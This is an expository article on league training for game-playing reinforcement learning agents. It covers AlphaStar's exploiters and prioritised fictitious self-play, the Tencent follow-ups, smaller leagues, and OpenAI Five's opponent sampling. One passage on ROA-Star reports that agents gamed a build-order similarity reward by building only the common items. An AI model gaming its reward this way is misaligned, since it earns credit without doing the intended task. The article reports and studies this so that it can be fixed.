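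After freezing a copy of itself, the main exploiter resets to the weights of the imitation network. If it kept training, it would probably keep refining the same attack, but starting over may lead it to a different weakness. The reset leaves it much weaker than the main agents, so it also plays older, weaker versions of them until it wins more often.

League exploiters are trained to find strategies that no agent in the league can beat. They play against the whole league, including other exploiters, and no agent is trained specifically to exploit them.

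### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Vinyals and colleagues point out that the equal shares of ordinary fictitious self-play waste many games on opponents that the learner beats almost every time. PFSP gives past opponent $B$ a probability of

$$\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)},$$

where $x_B$ is the learner's win rate against $B$, the sum covers all the candidate opponents, and $f$ is one of two weightings:

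$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p, \qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x).$$

The hard weighting favours opponents that beat the learner, and a larger $p$ makes the preference stronger. The other weighting is highest for opponents that the learner beats half the time. Suppose the learner has win rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 against three checkpoints. With $p = 2$, the hard weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The other weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50. Dividing each weight by its total gives the share of games:

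| Learner's win rate | Equal shares | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Hard weighting is the default. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use the other weighting because they would otherwise lose most of their games to much stronger opponents.

The hard weighting matters most when a single opponent has found a weakness. Suppose a main agent beats 99 checkpoints 90% of the time and always loses to one exploiter. If it plays every opponent equally often, the exploiter gets 1% of the games, and the main agent's average win rate is already 89%, so it gains little by learning a defence. With the hard weighting and $p = 2$, the 99 checkpoints have a total weight of 0.99 and the exploiter has a weight of 1, so the exploiter gets about half the games. Once the main agent wins half of its games against the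 exploiter, the exploiter's share falls to about 20%.

Vinyals and colleagues describe the hard weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the learner's worst result rather than its average result. Unlike PSRO, which solves the whole payoff matrix, PFSP needs only the learner's own row.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested each part of the system in smaller experiments that used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and training limited to 10 billion steps. The Elo ratings come from matches against a fixed set of test agents, on a scale where a program that never acts is rated 0 and the game's "elite" opponent is rated 603.

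They also measured relative population performance, which compares whole leagues. The two leagues play every agent in one against every agent in the other, which gives a payoff matrix $P$ of win probabilities. Each league then chooses the best mixture of its own agents, assuming that the other league does the same. If the equilibrium mixtures are $a$ and $b$, the first league's relative population performance is

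$$a^{\mathsf T} P\, b,$$

or its expected share of wins. Equally good leagues score 50%.

For example, suppose league A has an agent that always plays rock and one that always plays paper, while league B has an agent for each of the three moves. If a draw counts as half a win, each of A's agents averages 50% against B's three, so the leagues look equal by average results. In the equilibrium, A plays rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds, and B plays paper two-thirds of the time and scissors a third. A scores only 33% there because it has no scissors player.

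The results for AlphaStar were:

| Agents in the league | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three kinds | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped. The Elo gain of 284 points is smaller than it would be in chess, because Vinyals and colleagues used their own version of the rating formula. The paper gives two forms of it, under which a 284-point lead means a 67% or 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% under the standard Elo formula. They report one relative population performance figure per league without naming the opposing league, so the figures rank the three leagues but do not give the win rate of one against another.

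The test may favour the full league for two reasons. The test agents included 20 early league exploiters from the main training run, and only the full league had practised against opponents of that kind. Training exploiters also takes computation beyond that used for the main agents, and Vinyals and colleagues do not report how strong the main agents would have become if trained alone with the same total computation.

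However, the experiments were short. In 10 billion steps, a main agent freezes only five copies, and a main exploiter that used its full allowance of steps each time would complete two attempts. The exploiters may have contributed more over the 44 days of the full training run.

### Self-play was strong but forgetful

Other experiments used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by taking an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaging this over training.

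| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play (equal shares) | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play scored 246 Elo points higher than PFSP, but its agents lost most of their games against at least one of their own predecessors, as the rock-paper-scissors example predicts.

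Mixing the two methods kept the speed of self-play and removed most of the forgetting, but it raised the Elo rating by only 21 points. Elo alone therefore understates the benefit of mixing them.

Fictitious self-play had the lowest Elo of the four methods, although it is the only one with a proof of convergence. The proof applies only in the long run, and in 10 billion steps the method spent too many games on opponents it could already beat. DeepMind says that fictitious self-play was also not enough to produce strong agents in its earlier work on StarCraft.

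### Cycles among the exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles in the payoff matrix of the full league, meaning sets of three agents in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 of these cycles involved at least one exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents.

Part of the difference arises because exploiters outnumbered main agents, so many more sets of three included an exploiter. If a quarter of the 900 checkpoints were main agents, cycles were still over 200 times as common in sets with an exploiter (about 2.5%) as in sets without one (0.01%).

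Newer main agents consistently beat older ones and also beat the exploiters, almost as if the game were transitive. At every stage of training, the equilibrium of the league's payoff matrix put most of its weight on recent checkpoints. One main-agent checkpoint entered the equilibrium mixture on day 20 but had dropped out five days later, when newer agents had completely overtaken it.

This is good evidence that the main agents did not cycle among the league's strategies, but weaker evidence of how they would fare against strategies that were never in the league. To test those, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 extra agents without exploiters, each following a strategy from a hand-picked list, such as an early attack with cannons or an early move to flying units. The main agents beat a growing share of them as training went on. However, the 17 agents followed recognisable human plans and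 were not trained to exploit AlphaStar's weaknesses.

### How much came from human players

The largest effect in any of the Elo comparisons came from human data.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
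| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's easiest built-in opponent, which was rated 418. The gap between the top and bottom rows is 1,391 points, compared with 284 points for adding both kinds of exploiter.

Ordinary reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitation network, and the penalty for departing from that network's play added another 380. DeepMind's explanation is that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so the agent improves those first, uses the others less as they come to look worse, and eventually forgets them. The penalty keeps the harder strategies in use long enough to improve.

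These experiments do not show that learning StarCraft without human data is impossible, since the agent trained for only 10 billion steps. DeepMind says that even with a strong league there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge. But the published comparisons did not test the full league without human data, so they cannot separate the league's general effect from its effect on agents that already play like people.

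The exploiters also depend on human data, because each reset returns them to a network that already plays better than most people and can play a wide range of strategies. In a game with no recorded matches, an exploiter would have to learn from scratch after each reset. Vinyals and colleagues accept that imitation works only where many demonstrations exist, although they expect the league to work in any multiplayer game.

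The penalty also applies to exploiters, so they search for weaknesses mostly among strategies that resemble human play. This suits a program that will face human opponents, but gives less assurance that it can handle an opponent that plays in a way no person would.

### The December 2018 matches

DeepMind's first matches against professionals used an earlier league, which trained for 14 days and played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map. Its agents had no fixed roles. New agents branched from existing ones, each with its own goal, such as beating one particular rival or building more of a certain unit.

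AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December and, after another week of training, beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 on 19 December, according to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019). Wünsch, a Zerg specialist, played Protoss in the match. Komincz was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

DeepMind chose its agents for these matches by sampling from the equilibrium of the league's payoff matrix, without using the same agent twice. A professional who spotted a weakness in one game therefore faced a different agent in the next. This is a sensible way to play a non-transitive game, but it also meant that Komincz learned less from his five games than he would have from five games against one agent.

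The matches started an argument about speed. AlphaStar saw the whole visible map at once, while a human has to move a camera around it. It averaged 277 actions a minute to Komincz's 390, and DeepMind concluded that it had won by making better decisions. Korzekwa reports that many observers disagreed, believing it had controlled its units faster and more accurately than any human could. He considers them mostly right, although he found the comparison harder than it looks. DeepMind later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both professionals.

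DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019 and held one more game, in which Komincz beat a prototype that had to control the camera. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) gave the professionals' record as one win in eleven games. The prototype had trained for only seven days, but DeepMind's internal leaderboard had rated an agent with the same interface and amount of training above 7,000, higher than its estimate for Komincz. One loss is weak evidence that the rating was too high, but the rating was not based on any games against humans.

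### Ninety games on Battle.net

The finished version of AlphaStar was tested under harder conditions, playing all three races on four maps and viewing the game through a camera. DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, counting camera movements, and it took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw. It also chose in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to react to surprises.

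Each race had one network, the main agent, which played without instructions to follow any particular strategy. Blizzard's matchmaking system chose opponents from the players who had agreed to take part, and AlphaStar used anonymous accounts. After 27 days of league training it ranked in the top 0.5% of players. The final version, after 44 days, played 30 games with each race:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Ranked players below it | Wins against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg | Total wins |
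|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 18 of 30 |

Thirty games determine a rating only to within about 260 points either way. This estimate uses Blizzard's formula, which gives a player who is $d$ points ahead a win probability of about $\Phi(d/568)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Zerg agent's true rating could therefore have been as low as 5,575, which would still put it above 99.5% of ranked players. The overall result is solid, but the figures for single match-ups provide very little information.

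The new limits settled much of the argument about AlphaStar's speed. It averaged 183 to 211 effective actions a minute, depending on its race, slightly more than the 165 to 205 of its human opponents, but its fastest bursts were slower than theirs. Wünsch, who by then worked with the team and was an author of the paper, called the conditions "very fair". It is not clear that a higher limit would have made AlphaStar stronger. In the small Protoss experiments, the agent's Elo fell from 1,540 to 1,392 with no limit, possibly because it concentrated on controlling its units and explored fewer strategies.

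Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, worked from a reproduction of the system and questioned whether AlphaStar's matches against humans were fair. Vinyals and colleagues admit that there is no agreed standard of fairness for such matches. AlphaStar could select any set of its units at once, wherever they were, which humans can do only with more effort.

Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* quotes Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, who called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close" to world-champion level. He thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

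### The missing test of repeated play

Vinyals and colleagues say that the Battle.net games did not measure how easily an opponent could exploit AlphaStar over repeated play. Opponents did not know when they were facing AlphaStar, and most had little chance to study it. Scientific American reports that after 50 games some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind then stopped that stage of the test and switched accounts regularly in the next one to keep players from recognising them.

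Anonymity was the right choice for measuring ordinary strength, because opponents who knew they were playing a computer might have changed their style. But it ruled out the kind of fixed-map test that the Capture the Flag agents had failed. That test would have been close to normal conditions for StarCraft players, who practise on a small set of maps. After seeing the final version, Komincz said that as a professional he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

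AlphaStar had some protection against a patient opponent. Its network contained many strategies and chose among them at random, so knowing one of its plans did not reveal the next. The main exploiters' results against the league got worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues reasonably interpret as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. This evidence is limited to weaknesses that an exploiter could find in a short training run, since each main exploiter started again from the imitation network and had at most 4 billion steps to catch up with main agents that kept improving. An opponent that trained for longer against a frozen AlphaStar might have found more weaknesses.

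*VGC-Bench* (2025) reports such a test on agents for competitive Pokémon battles. The best agent learned by imitating human players and then by fictitious play. It won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players could adapt to it and beat it after enough games in a row. The researchers then froze the highest-rated agent in each of four settings and trained an exploiter against it. Like AlphaStar's exploiters, these started from a network that imitated human players. After 3 million steps, each exploiter won about 100% of its games. The Pokémon agents had trained without exploiters, so AlphaStar might have done better in this test.

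*Pluto*, a program for the older game StarCraft: Brood War that was public by July 2026, handles repeated opponents more directly. It tracks its wins and losses with each opening against each opponent and uses them to choose its next opening. If an opponent learns to beat one opening, Pluto will play it less often, but this would not fix a flaw that appears in every opening. A single network trained by self-play makes all the moves for all three races. Pluto's documentation includes no match results to show how strong it is.

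## Smaller leagues after AlphaStar

AlphaStar's league used 3,072 of Google's TPU cores, more than most other groups could afford. Two teams at Tencent, the Chinese games company, tried to run a StarCraft II league on less. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) copied DeepMind's league, found that its agents soon all played alike, and redesigned the exploiters. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave the exploiters explicit goals and trained an agent called ROA-Star.

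| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races and maps | 3 races, 4 maps | Zerg, 1 map | Protoss, 1 map |
| AI chips | 3,072 TPU cores | 288 GPUs | 256 GPUs |
| CPU cores | 50,400 | 12,600 | 18,400 |
| Steps a main agent processed per second | 46,000–50,000 | about 3,700 | 11,000 |
| Days of league training | 44 | 33 | 50 |
| Frozen agents produced | almost 900 | 117 | 768 |

### Why the copied league narrowed

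Han and colleagues first built a league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg. The agents kept getting stronger, but within five days nearly all of them were building the same five kinds of unit, having gradually dropped the others. An earlier run with a different network lasted 20 days and ended much the same way.

Much of the problem was that exploiters trained far more slowly on Tencent's hardware. The longest attempts by an AlphaStar main exploiter took about a day. The same number of steps would have taken Tencent more than ten days, so each exploiter would have made about three attempts in a month. With shorter attempts, Tencent's exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and an exploiter that loses nearly every game doesn't expose any weakness for the main agent to fix.

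The strategy summaries from human games, which had helped AlphaStar keep using unusual plans, also lost their effect on the main agent. In a two-day test, Han and colleagues rewarded the agent for following its summary in every game, instead of turning on each such reward a quarter of the time as usual. The agent then stayed closer to human openings but improved much more slowly.

Finally, Zerg against Zerg offers fewer strategies than a league with all three races. In recordings of AlphaStar's games against humans, Han and colleagues found that its Zerg agent built only four kinds of unit against other Zerg players. All four were among the five kinds that Tencent's copy still built. AlphaStar's final version played only six Zerg-against-Zerg games, but they suggest that the match-up itself may favour a narrow style, and that more computing might not have restored the missing units.

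### New exploiters for a small budget

The redesigned league began with more variety. Han and colleagues trained six extra copies of the imitation network, each on human games that featured a particular unit or plan, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. They dropped the league exploiters, kept the main exploiter and added three new kinds:

- A specific exploiter restarts from one of the six specialised networks, so it has a smaller range of play to search.
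- An evolutionary exploiter continues from whichever earlier exploiter of its kind does best against the current main agent.
- An adaptive evolutionary exploiter continues from an earlier one that wins 20–50% of its games against the main agent, choosing the one closest to 50%. If none qualifies, it starts again from the imitation network.

The last two keep what earlier exploiters learned, which saves the days that a full restart would take. But if evolutionary exploiters freeze copies too often, several strong agents with the same strategy enter the league in quick succession, and Han and colleagues found that this disrupted the main agent's training. They also wrote rules for a few rare but important decisions, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing signs of an air attack, and penalised the main agent for breaking them. An agent might make such a decision once in thousands of steps,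 so learning it by trial and error is very slow.

After five days on the same hardware, the new league used a much wider range of units than the copy. The finished main agent adapted to its opponent, such as by building Hydralisks against Mutalisks. Han and colleagues did not report games between the main agents of the two leagues, so they showed that their changes increased variety but not how much stronger the variety made the main agent.

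TStarBot-X won every game against a human player in the diamond tier and nine of ten against two human players in the higher master tier. Both master players normally played other races but had to use Zerg, so these results are weak evidence of how TStarBot-X would do against a Zerg specialist.

One exploiter, which walled off its base and quickly built Mutalisks, had a lasting effect on how the main agent played. While losing to this exploiter, the main agent learned to build anti-air defences whenever it saw a wall, before seeing any sign of aircraft. An opponent who builds a wall and attacks on the ground would benefit from that. Habits like this are more likely in a league with few strong exploiters, because each one takes up a large share of the main agent's games.

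### ROA-Star: exploiters with assignments

When Huang and colleagues rebuilt the league for Protoss, the exploiters' results got worse during training, as they had in AlphaStar. DeepMind had attributed this decline to more robust main agents, but Huang and colleagues thought the problem was the exploiters' unrestricted search through all of StarCraft II. They argued that such a search becomes less likely to find a weakness as the main agent improves, even if weaknesses remain.

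They therefore gave most exploiters a specific plan to follow, chosen from 193 strategy summaries of human games. The league records how often the main agent wins with each plan and how closely it follows it. When an exploiter resets, it takes one of three forms:

| Form | Chance | Plan | Starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 30% | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most | Current main agent |
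| Explorative | 50% | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least closely | Imitation network |
| Unconditioned | 20% | None | Imitation network |

Exploitative exploiters refine a plan that already works, while explorative ones try plans that the main agent has neglected. Each exploiter keeps its plan until the next reset.

Agents could easily game AlphaStar's reward for following a plan. It measured the overall similarity between the planned and actual build orders, so agents built the common items and skipped the ones that made the plan distinctive. Explorative exploiters earn reward only for items built before their first mistake, and an extra training signal pushes them towards the item they missed. Huang and colleagues tested this on six neglected plans. After 400 million steps, agents that had completed the earlier items went on to build the last one 50–80% of the time, whereas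 those trained with AlphaStar's reward never did.

ROA-Star also uses a separate network, trained on human games, to predict the opponent's hidden units, research and buildings from what the agent has seen so far. The agent receives this prediction as an input, and every 30 seconds it earns a reward if the prediction has become more accurate, which encourages it to send scouts. Adding this to the AlphaStar copy raised its win rate against four specialised opponents, from 22% to 52% against one and by 6 to 10 points against the others.

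Huang and colleagues then trained the full system and the AlphaStar copy for ten days each on the same hardware, and played every agent in both leagues against every other.

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70% | 84% |
| Main agent's lowest win rate against any agent | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The second row supports their explanation. One agent beat the copy's main agent 99% of the time, a weakness that the declining results of its own exploiters did not reveal. It is unknown whether the original AlphaStar had weaknesses as severe, because the copy used far less computing power. Huang and colleagues describe ROA-Star as using "orders of magnitude less resources than AlphaStar", but this overstates the difference. Its main agent trained for about 44 billion steps, roughly a quarter of what an AlphaStar main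 agent used.

### Sixty games against professionals

Huang and colleagues also tested ROA-Star in repeated play against the same professionals, which was never done with AlphaStar. Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, each played 20 games against ROA-Star in two sessions a week apart. They could watch recordings between games, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. Two of them chose a payment scheme that paid three times as much for a win as for a loss.

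ROA-Star won 32 of 60 games against three players, taking 10, 12 and 10 of the 20 it played against each. It led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. Two of them drew level after trailing, so they must have won more than half of their later games. Huang and colleagues conclude that no player found a strategy that beat the agent consistently. That is fair for 20 games, but the trend suggests that longer practice would have favoured the humans. ROA-Star also won three of five games against herO, who was ranked second among Protoss players at the time.

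### Leagues on one or two GPUs

A cheaper way to speed up exploiters is to use information the league already has. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, did this for the sword-fighting game *For Honor*, with a league of one main agent and one main exploiter on two GPUs. An exploiter normally gets a reward only at the end of a duel. Theirs also gets a small reward after each move:

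$$r'_t = r_t - \alpha\gamma \max_a Q_{\text{main}}(s_{t+1}, a).$$

Here $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $Q_{\text{main}}$ is the main agent's estimate of how well it will do from the next position $s_{t+1}$, and $\alpha$ (0.01 in this game) keeps the extra term small. The exploiter therefore earns more for moves that put the main agent in positions it considers bad. The extra term disappears at the end of a duel. In 100 hours, 16 of these exploiters reached an 85% win rate against the main agent, compared with 13 ordinary ones. In a separate comparison of the best run of each kind, the main agent trained with the new exploiters won 80% of 1,000 duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters. Bairamian and colleagues did not train a main agent without exploiters, so the experiment does not show how either league compares with plain self-play.

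Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, did make that comparison, in the fighting game *Street Fighter II*. They used no human games and started every method from the same network, which had learned to beat the game's strongest built-in opponent. Their simplest baseline trained two agents, one for each side of the screen, against each other. To estimate exploitability, they froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it.

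| Method | Training steps, in millions (left/right) | Best Elo (left/right) | Exploiter's win rate (left/right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning against each other | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The league's Elo ratings were much higher than the simple baseline's, but the league trained for about 14 times as many steps. The baseline had stopped improving by then, so more steps might not have helped it. The league was barely harder to exploit than the baseline. Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently, for example by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment.

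A league without exploiters gave a better result in drone racing. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for 27 hours on a single GPU. The policy raced against earlier checkpoints of itself 75% of the time and against a fixed pool of 20 policies the rest of the time. Four of the policies in the pool had learned to fly alone and ignored other drones, and the other 16 came from a run in which four agents learned together.

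In 64,000 simulated races with four drones, the league policy completed more of the course than any other method, with an average lap of 4.96 seconds. Fictitious self-play, which trained only against past checkpoints, completed about 80% of the course and averaged 5.06 seconds a lap. The policies trained alone were the fastest, at 4.93 seconds, and won the most races, but they crashed in most races. The agents trained together avoided one another almost perfectly by taking different racing lines. However, they completed only about 60% of the course when each raced against copies of itself, because, like the walkers in the corridor, they had learned a convention that worked only with their training partners.

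The league policy also raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. It finished all five one-on-one races, while he completed 53% of the course on average, often crashing as he tried to catch up. Its drones received exact positions from a motion-capture system while he flew by onboard camera, so the races were not an even test of piloting skill.

Training against old checkpoints does not always help on a small budget. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents for a four-player card game on a laptop, with 320,000 games per run. Against three copies of the strongest scripted player, an agent trained against its current self won 43.5% of games (25% would be average), and one trained against its own checkpoints won 40.6%. Patwa's explanation is that a short run has too few games to use many on opponents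 the agent already beats. The gap is within the margin of error for 1,000 test games and one run per method, although self-play also did better against the two weaker scripted players and with a second learning algorithm. None of these tests used an opponent trained to find the agent's weaknesses, and checkpoints should help most against that kind of opponent.

In some games, variety comes from the game itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how agents for *Honor of Kings*, a team battle game, learned to play with 40 heroes. The agents first trained by self-play with fixed line-ups. A single network then learned to imitate them and continued self-play with random line-ups.

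### Alpha-Kitten: teachers and outside opponents

In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) used a league to study what the training opponents contribute. The game is two-player *Exploding Kittens*, in which a player who draws the exploding card without a "Defuse" card loses. Players cannot see each other's hands, and luck plays a large part.

Training began with five agents that learned by different algorithms. A single network then learned to imitate six teachers, with a separate part for each. In the main recipe, the teachers were the five agents and a rule-based program. Finally, the network played 1.25 million games against frozen copies of itself and a pool of fixed opponents, chosen by a form of PFSP that favours even matches.

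The imitating network was weaker than its best teacher, with an Elo rating of 1054 against 1155. Ananda Kumar then compared recipes with different teachers and opponents, training each one twice, with a different learning algorithm for the league stage each time. The 20 best agents from all recipes met in a playoff. They also played a rule-based program and two language models of about 30 billion parameters, which received the same information as the agents.

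| Recipe | Agents in the playoff | Average place out of 20 | Win rate against the rule-based program | Language models' score against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six varied teachers | 5 | 14.0 | 95.4% | 14.8% |
| The same, with more games against fixed opponents | 3 | 17.7 | 97.3% | 7.3% |
| Six checkpoints of one GRPO agent | 9 | 5.4 | 93.2% | 11.6% |
| Six checkpoints of one PPO agent | 1 | 18.0 | 91.0% | 13.0% |
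| No teachers | 2 | 10.0 | 94.8% | 12.4% |

(GRPO is a learning algorithm that compares each game's result with the average of a group of games against the same opponent.)

Varied teachers produced a stronger agent than six copies from a PPO run, but not a stronger one than six copies from one GRPO run. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the number of different teachers, and the GRPO agent was the better teacher despite being the weaker player. One of the varied teachers won only 63% of its games against a player that moves at random. The GRPO recipe changed the league's fixed opponents as well as the teachers, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Every run used the same random seed.

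The first two rows differ in only one setting, so comparing them is cleaner. The second recipe drew its opponent from the fixed pool alone at least 40% of the time. Its agents did best against all the outside opponents but finished near the bottom against other trained agents. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent that mostly plays its own copies learns to beat strong players that play like it, while fixed opponents prepare it for unfamiliar play.

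### Choosing which agent to keep

Ananda Kumar ranked the agents by an Elo-style rating, which rewards winning more games in total, and by the number of opponents each agent beat over a series of games. For example, an agent that beats two opponents 70–30 and loses to two others 45–55 wins 57.5% of its games but beats only half its opponents. An agent that beats three opponents 52–48 and loses to the fourth 48–52 wins 51% of its games but beats three-quarters of its opponents.

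The same thing happened in the tournaments. Two agents came out on top, depending on the method:

| | First round, 50 agents: games won | First round: opponents beaten | Playoff, 20 agents: games won | Playoff: opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from the GRPO recipe | 57.0% | 47 of 49 | 54.5% | 19 of 19 |
| Agent from the varied-teacher recipe | 58.5% | 38 of 49 | 53.9% | 8 of 19 |

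The second agent ranked first of 50 by rating because it won heavily against weak opponents, but it lost to most of the others in the playoff. Its first-round win rates against different opponents ranged from 37% to 76%, while the GRPO agent's ranged from 49% to 70%.

No ranking of the agents could match all their head-to-head results. In 15% of the possible trios from the top 20, the agents beat each other in a circle (A beat B, B beat C and C beat A), compared with an expected 25% if every pairing were a coin toss. Some of these circles are probably noise between agents of nearly equal strength, but in 26 of the 190 pairs the lower-rated agent won by a clear margin.

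Total games won is a sensible measure for an agent that will mostly play casual opponents, but worst results matter more for one that will face strong rivals. The GRPO agent is the better choice against strong rivals because it beat every other agent in the playoff. No mixture of the others could win more than half its games against it, so it is an equilibrium strategy among those 20 agents. When no agent beats all the others, an engineer can keep several and pick one at random before each game, as DeepMind did in AlphaStar's first matches against professionals.

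The same choice comes up during training if a league has limited room. In the league of the poker agent *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a new agent replaces the lowest-rated member if its own rating is higher. This rule could remove an agent that has a low overall rating but is the only one that can beat the current learner. *AlphaExploitem* reduces this risk by also training against old checkpoints and a set of deliberately flawed players.

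Results within a league are a poor guide to play outside it. In Alpha-Kitten, an agent's place in the playoff was almost unrelated to its results against the language models (correlation −0.12). If the final opponents will be people or unfamiliar programs, engineers need to keep some outside opponents out of training and choose agents by their results against them. The latest checkpoint is not always the best. The playoff winner was saved 870,000 games into its run, and the version saved at 1.25 million games finished third.

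None of these tournaments measures how well an agent holds up against a determined opponent. Engineers who expect opponents to study their agent can train a new exploiter against each finalist, as in *FightLadder*, and compare how often the exploiters win.

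## Dota 2 and Go, where strong agents were trained without a league

Agents trained without a league have become very strong at both the video game Dota 2 and Go. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained mostly against itself, beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. The strongest Go programs also learn by self-play, and they play far better than any human. But they can still have weaknesses, and researchers trained an exploiter that beat one of them in nearly every game, using a strategy that loses to amateurs.

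### A single agent for Dota 2

Two teams of five players compete in Dota 2, and each player controls one hero with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the other team's base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions per hero.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes one continuous training run from June 2018 to April 2019. Five copies of the same network controlled the five heroes. The network learned without human games, using the general-purpose algorithm PPO. It was rewarded for events such as collecting resources as well as for winning, and OpenAI subtracted the other team's rewards so that one side's gain was the other's loss. The engineers adapted the existing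 network and continued training whenever the game or the network's design changed, which happened more than twenty times.

OpenAI also simplified the game. The agent could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and neither side could use items that let a player control several units at once. The agent bought items according to hand-written rules.

OpenAI Five played its current self in 80% of training games and an older version of itself in the other 20%. Berner and colleagues included the old versions to prevent strategy collapse, their term for the forgetting that plain self-play causes. AlphaStar's main agents also trained against current and past versions of themselves, but OpenAI Five had no equivalent of AlphaStar's exploiters.

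### How OpenAI chose the old opponents

Each old version $i$ has a quality score $q_i$, and the system picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

Every ten training iterations, a copy of the current agent joins the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. If the learner beats version $i$, that version's score falls:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}, \qquad \eta = 0.01,$$

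where $N$ is the number of versions in the pool. If the learner loses, the score stays the same.

Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for the fact that the learner meets some versions more often than others. Suppose the learner beats version $i$ in a share $w_i$ of their games. One game against a randomly picked old version then lowers $q_i$ on average by

$$p_i \cdot w_i \cdot \frac{\eta}{N p_i} = \frac{\eta\, w_i}{N}.$$

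So a version's score falls in proportion to the learner's win rate against it, regardless of how often the two play. With a pool of 100 versions and 40,000 games against them, the score of a version that always loses drops by 0.01 × 40,000 / 100 = 4 points, and the score of one that loses half its games drops by 2. If the two scores started equal, the learner now plays the harder version $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the easier one.

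The rule has a similar purpose to AlphaStar's PFSP but responds differently when the learner starts losing to an old opponent. PFSP raises that opponent's share of games, whereas OpenAI's rule can never raise its score. A version three points below the top gets only 5% as many games as the top version, and it catches up only as the others' scores fall. In the pool of 100, catching up would take at least 30,000 games, and longer in a larger pool.

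Berner and colleagues plotted which opponents the agent faced early in training. While the agent was improving quickly, it rarely played old versions of itself, because it had already beaten them many times. When progress slowed, it played a much wider range of past versions.

### Variety without a population

A league gets much of its variety from its agents. OpenAI got it by changing the game itself at random:

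- Each team received five random heroes. A pool of 17 heroes allows 6,188 different teams of five.
- The scripts swapped, added or removed some of the usual items, so the agent learned to face equipment it would not buy itself.
- Heroes started with random changes to their money, speed, armour and other attributes.
- Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, had anything from no health to full health. An agent that met only the full-strength monster early on would learn to avoid it and might never try again.
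- Each hero had to stay in certain lanes, the paths that connect the two bases. Earlier agents had tended to walk down one lane as a group of five, which won fights but gave up the resources elsewhere.

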